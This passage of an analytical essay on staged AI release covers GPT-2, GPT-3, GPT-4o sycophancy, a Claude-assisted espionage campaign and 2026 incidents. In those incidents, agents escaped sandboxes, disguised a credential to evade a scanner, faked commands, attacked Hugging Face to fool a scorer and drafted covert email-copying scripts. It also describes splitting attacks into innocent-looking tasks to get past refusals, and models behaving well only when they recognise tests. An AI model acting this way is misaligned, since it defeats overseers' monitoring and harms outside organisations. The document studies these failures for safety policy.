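The duties on developers of the most capable models come closer to covering that risk, because they include assessing harms that could spread widely through the companies that build on those models. The Act's code of practice requires developers to always assess four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Developers must look for other systemic risks too, but the definition concerns harms specific to the most advanced capabilities, so an ordinary fault that caused a thousand firms to pay the wrong invoices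 might not meet it.

### Whether separate decisions make AI safer

A single authority that approved one agent for every firm could put all the firms on the same model in the same month. When firms decide separately, some wait, which limits the damage if someone finds a flaw early. If only 180 of a thousand firms had adopted the model by then, the flaw would not affect the other 820.

The adoption figures give this argument some support. About a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs were limiting their use of AI, and Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the main limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb. But the delay is shortest at the largest firms, where a failure could affect the most people.

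Checks by individual companies also help. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly kept customer-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents, partly because mistakes could damage their reputations. A deploying firm knows its own work better than a model developer does. Its checks can catch a flaw shared by every copy of a model if they do not depend on that model. For example, an accountant might notice a forged invoice that a second copy of the model would approve for the same reason as the first.

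The case for variety is weaker because firms have little reason to choose a model just because others do not use it. Suppose a thousand firms use the same model, which has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of a flaw that makes them all fail, and 500 switch to a second model with a 0.12 per cent risk. If the two models' flaws are independent, the chance that all thousand firms fail in the same year falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 830,000. But the chance that at least half fail more than doubles, to about 0.22 per cent, and each firm that switches accepts a higher risk. Most of the benefit of switching goes to people who depend on the firms as a group.

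Concentration also has an advantage, because outside evaluators can study a handful of models more thoroughly than hundreds. To weigh these effects, regulators would first need to know which firms depend on which models. Some firms may not know exactly which models they use, because a product such as HubSpot's selects the model automatically.

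## What developers have learned from releasing language models in stages

A developer cannot test every agent that other companies will build on its model. Supporters of iterative deployment see this as a reason to release models early, because use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI has publicly defended this approach for years and has published much of the evidence for judging it.

### The case for learning from use

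OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the reasoning behind staged release. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden leap. In that case, earlier models would reveal little about AGI, and a developer could only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it can learn from people's experience with each one how to make the next one safer.

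The argument for releasing language models in stages rests on three claims. First, no laboratory can foresee what millions of people will do with a general-purpose model. Second, society needs time to adapt, and adapts more easily to several modest improvements than to one large one. Third, mistakes in small releases affect few people before the developer corrects them.

These claims hold only if the developer can see how people use the model, each model resembles the one before, and the release is small. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, doubts that successive models are similar enough. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and change little, but that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from its old ones.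 OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Five episodes between 2019 and 2026 provide most of the evidence.

| Episode | What the developer expected | What happened | Could testing before release have found it? | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Malicious uses such as disinformation | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in nine months | Partly: research partners made the main findings | Released the full model, with a program to detect its output |
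| GPT-3, 2020–22 | Political influence campaigns | Spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play | The kinds of misuse, yes; how common they were, no | Wrote new policies and widened its monitoring |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A subtle improvement | The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulses | Yes | Restored the old version, added tests and let bad behaviour block a launch |
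| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Growing use of AI in cyberattacks | Hackers had Claude do most of the work of an attack | The method, yes; how soon attackers would use it, no | Banned the accounts and improved detection |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Existing tests would reveal unwanted behaviour | The model broke out of its sandbox and disguised a credential | Yes, with longer tests in a sealed environment | Paused the model, then monitored whole sessions |

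### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it could write a few coherent paragraphs. OpenAI instead released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says that the intervals between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

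People still disagree about how to characterize the GPT-2 release. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI at first simply withheld the model and began to call its approach a "staged release" only in May, and that some researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI presented GPT-2 as an example of its old, excessively cautious approach. Miles Brundage, who took part in the release discussions and later headed policy research at OpenAI, replied that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one.

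The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. That August, OpenAI said that its partners' findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release the largest one. Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. According to Nolan, he thought the 2025 statement implied that a company should keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Thiokol's engineers faced the same demand for proof of danger the night before Challenger's launch.

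Much of what OpenAI learned came from four research organisations that it allowed to study the full GPT-2 model before its public release. One showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda. OpenAI learned less from public use. It found "no strong evidence of misuse", but it could not monitor people running downloaded copies on their own computers.

Another partner, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This compared the full model with the release just before it. The gain over the 355-million version, released in May, was more than four times as large. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so the choice of baseline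 probably did no harm in this case.

OpenAI also learned that it could not reliably detect text written by its own model. Its detector caught about 95 per cent of such text. If one article in a hundred were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human-written articles, it would flag 95 articles correctly and 495 wrongly out of every 10,000, so about five in six flags would be false.

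A developer cannot always choose how long it has to learn between stages. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Stability AI had even less time in 2022. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the company first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's computers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Research on a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

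### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and, from June 2020, let outside developers send it requests. This let the company start with a small group, see how people used the model, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that the company learned far more this way than it could have from research alone.

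OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material under false pretences. But it caught hundreds of people and groups attempting many other kinds of misuse, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A trial showed that these limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

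Testers could have thought of medical spam without releasing a model, but they could hardly have known how common it would be. This is good evidence that laboratories cannot foresee how people will use their models. But a company learns only about the misuse it catches, and mass advertising is much easier to notice than a campaign whose organisers are trying to stay hidden.

The original fear about influence operations may also have been premature rather than mistaken. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists them among seven kinds of harm that the company had disrupted since December 2025, and includes state propaganda institutions among those responsible. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the report does not show how common these operations are. But a developer that had stopped preparing for them after seeing how people misused GPT-3 would not have been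 ready for these cases.

OpenAI also admitted that it had first regarded GPT-3 as a research project, and so had removed less of the toxic text from its training data than it might have for a product. GPT-3 became a product before its safeguards were adequate for one.

### GPT-4o and the test that users passed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

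OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last part of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The office assistant's two mail permissions are also dangerous because of how they combine.

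OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the launch. An A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it. OpenAI released the new version because users liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

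The A/B test was a small deployment, and its result was misleading. People often like flattery, so asking whether they liked the model could not show that its responses were too flattering. A bigger trial with the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result. What developers learn from use therefore depends on what they measure as well as how many people take part.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if testers could not measure them and users seemed happy. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The update changed the model only slightly, but it reached a huge number of people within two days.

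The quick reversal shows that a developer can correct a mistake in a model it hosts, at least when the older version is still available (GPT-4o's later retirement was a much larger withdrawal). It does not show that the mistake was small, and ChatGPT's users had not volunteered to help find it. Weeks earlier, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, had told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose people to harmful behaviour before developers had fully dealt with it.

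### Espionage in small pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to attack. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

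Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests. The hackers told it they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so Claude could do each one without seeing what it was for. The hackers deliberately exploited the weakness that critics see in gradual deployment, where reviewers judge each step alone.

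Testers could have tried the same trick before release, but they would have found it much harder to predict when a well-resourced group would make the effort. Anthropic had already measured AI's cyber capabilities doubling in six months and was tracking real attacks, but it was still struck by how quickly attackers used those capabilities at scale.

The campaign also took a lot of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the controlling software, and that this was the hardest part. The hackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Klein estimates that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

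Outside experts could verify little of this. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report gave defenders no technical traces to search for and described techniques that existing tools could detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared traces privately with organisations that had agreements with it. Those organisations could adapt their defences sooner than everyone else, so the episode only partly supports the claim that release helps society prepare.

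Anthropic banned the accounts, improved the programs that detect cyber misuse and started developing earlier warnings of autonomous attacks. Ten months later, it reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Attackers also learn from deployment. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it.

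Encouragingly, none of the misuse in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, apart from a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect misuse.

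### A model that would not stop at the sandbox

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI let a limited group inside the company use it under monitoring.

Even a restricted deployment can have effects that nobody can reverse. In one internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the competition's instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the competition's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access and then publishing its method. OpenAI quickly closed the entry,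 but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when it needed the key. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

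OpenAI paused the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole session and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no figures. It judged the ones the safeguards missed to be low in severity.

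Some of those severity ratings look lenient. In one case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to stop in its working environment, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to enter parts of the system that belonged to other employees. These incidents were minor if severity means the harm that occurred, but judged by what the model attempted, they were near misses, which people easily mistake for evidence of safety.

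OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode supports limited, monitored use with the power to stop it. It is much weaker evidence for early release to the public, because the public never had the model. The escape from the sandbox also happened during an evaluation, so longer evaluations in a properly sealed environment might have revealed the same persistence without publishing anything. Whatever OpenAI had learned from this model did not prevent its agents from attacking Hugging Face a week before the report came out.

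### Misuse and misaligned goals

Most of these lessons concern actual or possible misuse by people. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a product fault, but also a mild case of misalignment, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for pleasing users and got more flattery than it wanted. The long-running model comes closest to the failure Carlsmith fears, since it knowingly got around restrictions. But it was pursuing tasks people had given it, and it explained what it was doing when it disguised the token.

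Learning from use would be least reliable for a model that hid a goal of its own, and none of the five episodes involved such a model. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is faulty. If a faulty model would have a one in five chance of causing visible trouble at each stage, nine stages without trouble reduce the chance that the model is faulty to about 1.5 per cent. But if a faulty model would behave well until it had much more access, that chance is still 10 per cent after the same nine stages.

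### Whether the lessons lasted

Findings about one model often did not hold for the next. Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect, and OpenAI expected this trend to continue. Years of use had not shown that one sandbox was secure, because earlier models had given up when they reached its limits. If each escape attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, a model that gives up after three attempts will escape about 3 per cent of the time, while a model that makes 200 attempts in the same sandbox will escape about 87 per cent of the time.

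Some working methods have stayed useful from one model to the next. OpenAI limited early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and to its long-running model in 2026, which gave it a chance to correct problems before more people could use the models. Developers can also turn a past failure, such as sycophancy, into a test for every later model.

OpenAI has had to learn repeatedly that tests do not catch every problem. In 2022, it said that existing tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice. In 2025, it said that its tests would not catch everything, and in 2026 that no fixed set of tests could anticipate every behaviour. These statements are probably all true, and they are a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release, but OpenAI could not use them to predict what its tests would miss next.

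### Who wrote the record

Developers wrote most of this history, and a company that has decided to release a model has a reason to describe its failures as useful lessons. OpenAI claimed in 2022 that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but nobody had tested the two side by side. Its admissions of error are more credible because they embarrass the company. Users could also see GPT-4o's flattery for themselves, but outsiders know about the long-running model's behaviour mainly because OpenAI chose to describe it.

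*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board, rather than the developer, could decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, so their evidence would be more independent. Such a board would be most useful if it also covered models that companies use only internally, because no customer can notice when something is wrong with them.

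## When gradual deployment gives a warning that can be used

A usable warning is a harm or near miss that people notice, understand and act on before a much larger harm of the same kind occurs. Supporters of gradual deployment expect small failures to provide such warnings, but a failure must meet six conditions to do so.

### Six conditions

Gradual deployment gives a usable warning only if small harms come before large ones of the same kind. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Automated trading may have contributed, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites this case. There was no such mild first sign with CFCs, because the ozone loss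 scientists found over Antarctica was already severe.

Gradual deployment gives a usable warning only if someone notices the harm. ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in their own conversations. But no one in the Australian government noticed when an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

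People must also find the right cause of the problem. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its success in testing came from information that would arrive too late to help predict it. Once people know this, they can remove that information from the tool's inputs. But when agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services in July 2026, the security team rebuilt the service without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and the agents soon began using it the same way again.

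A warning from one system helps with the next only if the two are similar. Engineers have spent more than two decades improving self-driving cars by letting each version drive in somewhat more realistic conditions than the one before. Much of what they learned from one version probably applied to the next. By contrast, the long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 often kept trying when it reached the limits of a sandbox, where its predecessors had given up.

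A warning can be used only if there is time to respond. Governments agreed to cut CFCs two years after scientists reported ozone losses over Antarctica, which was soon enough to prevent much larger losses. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they took only about a day to get from finding login details to running their own code on its servers.

Finally, someone must have the power to act on the warning and be willing to do so. OpenAI was able and willing to pause training after that attack. In 1925, the US Surgeon General had no power to ban leaded petrol. The managers who could have delayed Challenger's launch chose not to the night before.

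If each condition has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, a failure has only a 26 per cent chance of meeting all six. Five failures would give a 78 per cent chance of at least one usable warning, so we can reasonably expect to learn something from a series of small accidents. But if all five go unnoticed for the same reason, such as a monitor that no one switched on, they are no more useful than one.

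### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell tests from real use. If an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, small harms may not appear during testing, and people are less likely to notice them later.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in a hundred, but never when it recognises a test. A developer that runs 1,000 tests is almost certain to see a problem if the model recognises none of them. The chance falls to 63 per cent if the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, and to 1 per cent if it recognises 99.9 per cent. In the last case, the developer would probably release the model, which would then misbehave about 10,000 times in a million customer tasks. The size of the release would determine the scale of the first harms.

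Monitoring after release is also a kind of test. A model that can tell when someone is checking may misbehave only when no one is, so the developer's records could show no problems while the harm continues. Complaints from outside victims offer some protection, because they can reveal harm that the developer's monitoring missed.

A model can also behave worse in a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure in one evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it means that results from one setting can be a poor guide to another.

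### The economic case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a mathematical argument for adopting a promising but dangerous technology slowly. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. They make four main assumptions:

- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
- It may or may not lead to a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives at a random time.
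- After a disaster, the damage in each sector using the technology is proportional to the technology's quality, so a more capable technology does more harm.
- Some of those sectors cannot switch back.

Let μ be the current probability that there will be a disaster, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if there will be one. Each year without a disaster is evidence that there will not be one, so μ falls:

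dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the example, μ starts at 20 per cent, and if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

A sector should adopt the technology when:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the loss is the present value of future damage plus the difference in output from giving up the old technology. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt first, and the others should follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows.

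Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology and 2.6 per cent with the new one, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of sectors get stuck. The formula then recommends that about 3 per cent of sectors adopt the technology within 20 years, 29 per cent within 30 and 78 per cent within 40. If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years rather than about 40. A faster-growing technology does more damage to a sector that gets stuck with it. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay costs relatively little. (Where the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.)

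These figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that no one knows the real values. In the formula, though, much depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive, however likely a disaster was, because the damage in their model stops when the sector switches back. But a disaster that killed people immediately would be irreversible even if everyone stopped using the technology the next day.

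They also assume that people learn as time passes, and just as quickly whether the technology is used everywhere or nowhere. Slow adoption helps because fewer sectors are exposed when a disaster happens. The result therefore supports caution better than it supports OpenAI's claim that release is a way to learn.

If harm appears only once use or capability passes a hidden threshold, years without harm below that threshold are no longer evidence of safety. The probability that the threshold exists would still be 20 per cent after 40 years, unless research had provided other evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could increase the risk or help people learn about it. They suggest that this might justify experiments in a few sectors, but leave the question for future work.

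### Whether adoption is already slow

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower process of building useful products and changing how people work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to change their layout and organisation to benefit from it. Adoption is slower still in dangerous work, because of regulation and because complex models are hard to test.

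If they are right, people will usually have time to respond to a warning, even if the models improve quickly. They argue that risk comes mainly from deployment rather than development, and recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. But the limits they describe are weakest inside AI companies, which have no factories to rebuild and whose staff are eager to use the product. The main incidents of 2026 involved models in training, testing or internal use. Although the harm was limited, these incidents are strong evidence that development is not a minor source of risk.

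People also debate whether slower progress in AI would be safer. Smaller steps make each system more like the last, and longer intervals between them leave more time to correct faults. But slow progress also gives society time to become dependent on AI and lets more organisations catch up with the leaders, and each year without a catastrophe makes people who worry about one seem more alarmist. A sudden danger may get more careful attention because it is obvious when to check for it. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. It is less obvious when to check whether an AI office assistant has too many permissions.

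Slower progress probably makes warnings more useful on balance, because responding to them takes time. But the benefit depends on people using that time to look for problems, and in 2026 they often found problems late.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether several of its models, running with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software vulnerabilities. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes what Cotra learned as one of three outside investigators.

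OpenAI had already seen several signs of trouble, according to its own account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| What the agents did | Who noticed | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| In May, they began leaving one another messages in an internal software store, and got on to the internet through it | An OpenAI team, in late May | The people who led the July response did not know how significant this was |
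| In late June, they used the store to move through the network | A monitoring tool, on 27 June | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| On 4 July, they overloaded the store | The security team, by 5 July | It rebuilt the store, but by 8 July the agents were sending messages and reaching the internet again |
| From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, which announced the attack on 16 July | It did not know which model was responsible |
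| By 19 July, they had taken control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An OpenAI security alert, on 19 July | OpenAI linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

People noticed small incidents before the larger one. The team that saw the messages in late May saw them about six weeks before the attack. The information did not reach the right people, and the staff who received the June alert did not think it justified stopping. OpenAI later said that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

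OpenAI also had a tool that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It was already using versions of this tool on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That might have been enough warning if staff had taken the alert more seriously than the one in June.

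Finding the cause was harder. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's answers. Cotra had expected the same, but found that the agents already knew how to get the answers. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the scorer. Protecting the answers better would not have removed that motive.

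OpenAI found other likely causes. It had accidentally rewarded similar cheating in training, and had given the agents tasks that its models had never solved. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of all tasks (198 of 898), but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed in their messages. This suggests that a model needs an acceptable way to give up, as well as a stronger sandbox.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI. A full investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies work. That could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

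Cotra worries that future warnings will be harder to see. In about 7 per cent of the records she and her colleagues examined, an agent faked actions by appearing to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the same methods could mislead a person. In Cotra's personal judgement, the attack was more than halfway from earlier cheating to an AI takeover, though there is no agreed way to measure this. Some agents refused to take part, which suggests that their training still had some effect.

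### Similar incidents at other companies

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's cases involved three organisations and dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed another case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief report on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026).

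The problem therefore extended beyond one company's models and one badly designed test. Disclosing the April and May cases earlier could have given OpenAI a reason to check its own evaluations before July.

The known cases may be a small share of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims, and the 80 cases were not necessarily successful attacks. If the figure is correct, outsiders could learn from at most a third of the cases OpenAI knew about.

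### The 84-day delay over Medicare

The Medicare breach happened before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI discovered it afterwards. An agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes Medicare statistics, although the site had repeatedly blocked it. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June, 23 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had noticed at the time, it would have had that much warning that its agents might break into other organisations' computers to finish a task.

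OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. (The gap is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.) The length of task that AI can complete, as METR measures it, has recently doubled about every four months, or 122 days. At that rate, the growth over the delay was:

2^(84/122) ≈ 1.6

If the best model could complete a 10-hour task in June, the best model in September could complete a task of about 16 hours. The danger does not necessarily grow at the same rate, but the government was learning about a system that was probably no longer the most capable.

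Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the delay using documents released by the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching old records, and reported it 29 days later. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

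Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but had learned that it was better to share partial information. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, but the agency could have taken a statistics website offline with little disruption while it checked the report. Officials rated the incident as low in impact, which fairly described the harm, but the incident was also a near miss.

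Faster reporting can have the same effect as slower progress. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the delay from 84 days to 28 would have reduced the growth in task length during the delay from a factor of 1.6 to about 1.17. Developers would have to slow progress to one doubling a year to achieve the same reduction without faster reporting. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this.

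### The pauses and what recurred

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this second pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI used the time to isolate its sandboxes better and monitor more of its models' reasoning. Staff had let the evaluation continue in June, but OpenAI now told them to stop an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

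On 20 September, another OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing problems but was still slow to stop them. It is unclear whether the 30-minute rule applied, because it covers only the most severe alerts.

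OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again, and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had AI agents attack its research systems to test them. The agents found unknown software vulnerabilities, escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these faults and said that no agent had found an easy route to the internet that it could also hide from the monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said later in October that they had found several more vulnerabilities.

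The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept delay in response to a warning. They gave OpenAI time to fix particular weaknesses, but 11 days is much less than the weeks or months a full investigation of the causes might take. OpenAI also cut off internet access for frontier training, a more general protection because it does not depend on knowing which vulnerability an agent will find next.

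On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no harm occurred. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection. If that is right, training meant to protect people's email taught an agent to spy on it, and more of the same training could make the problem worse.

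## Withdrawing a deployed model and what it costs

A warning is of little use if no one can undo the step that caused the problem. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why undoing it is often hard. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. One example is leaded petrol, which the United States took 23 years to phase out.

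Collingridge recommended small steps, flexible designs and decisions spread among many people, rather than waiting for proof of safety. Mistakes would then do little damage, and people would learn from them quickly. He also advised against technologies that cannot be managed in this way. His argument therefore supports gradual deployment only while people can still reverse the steps. The firm with the office assistant could have closed the chat window at step 1 and lost very little. By step 8, it would have to find people to answer the mail and pay the invoices.

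### What a developer can take back

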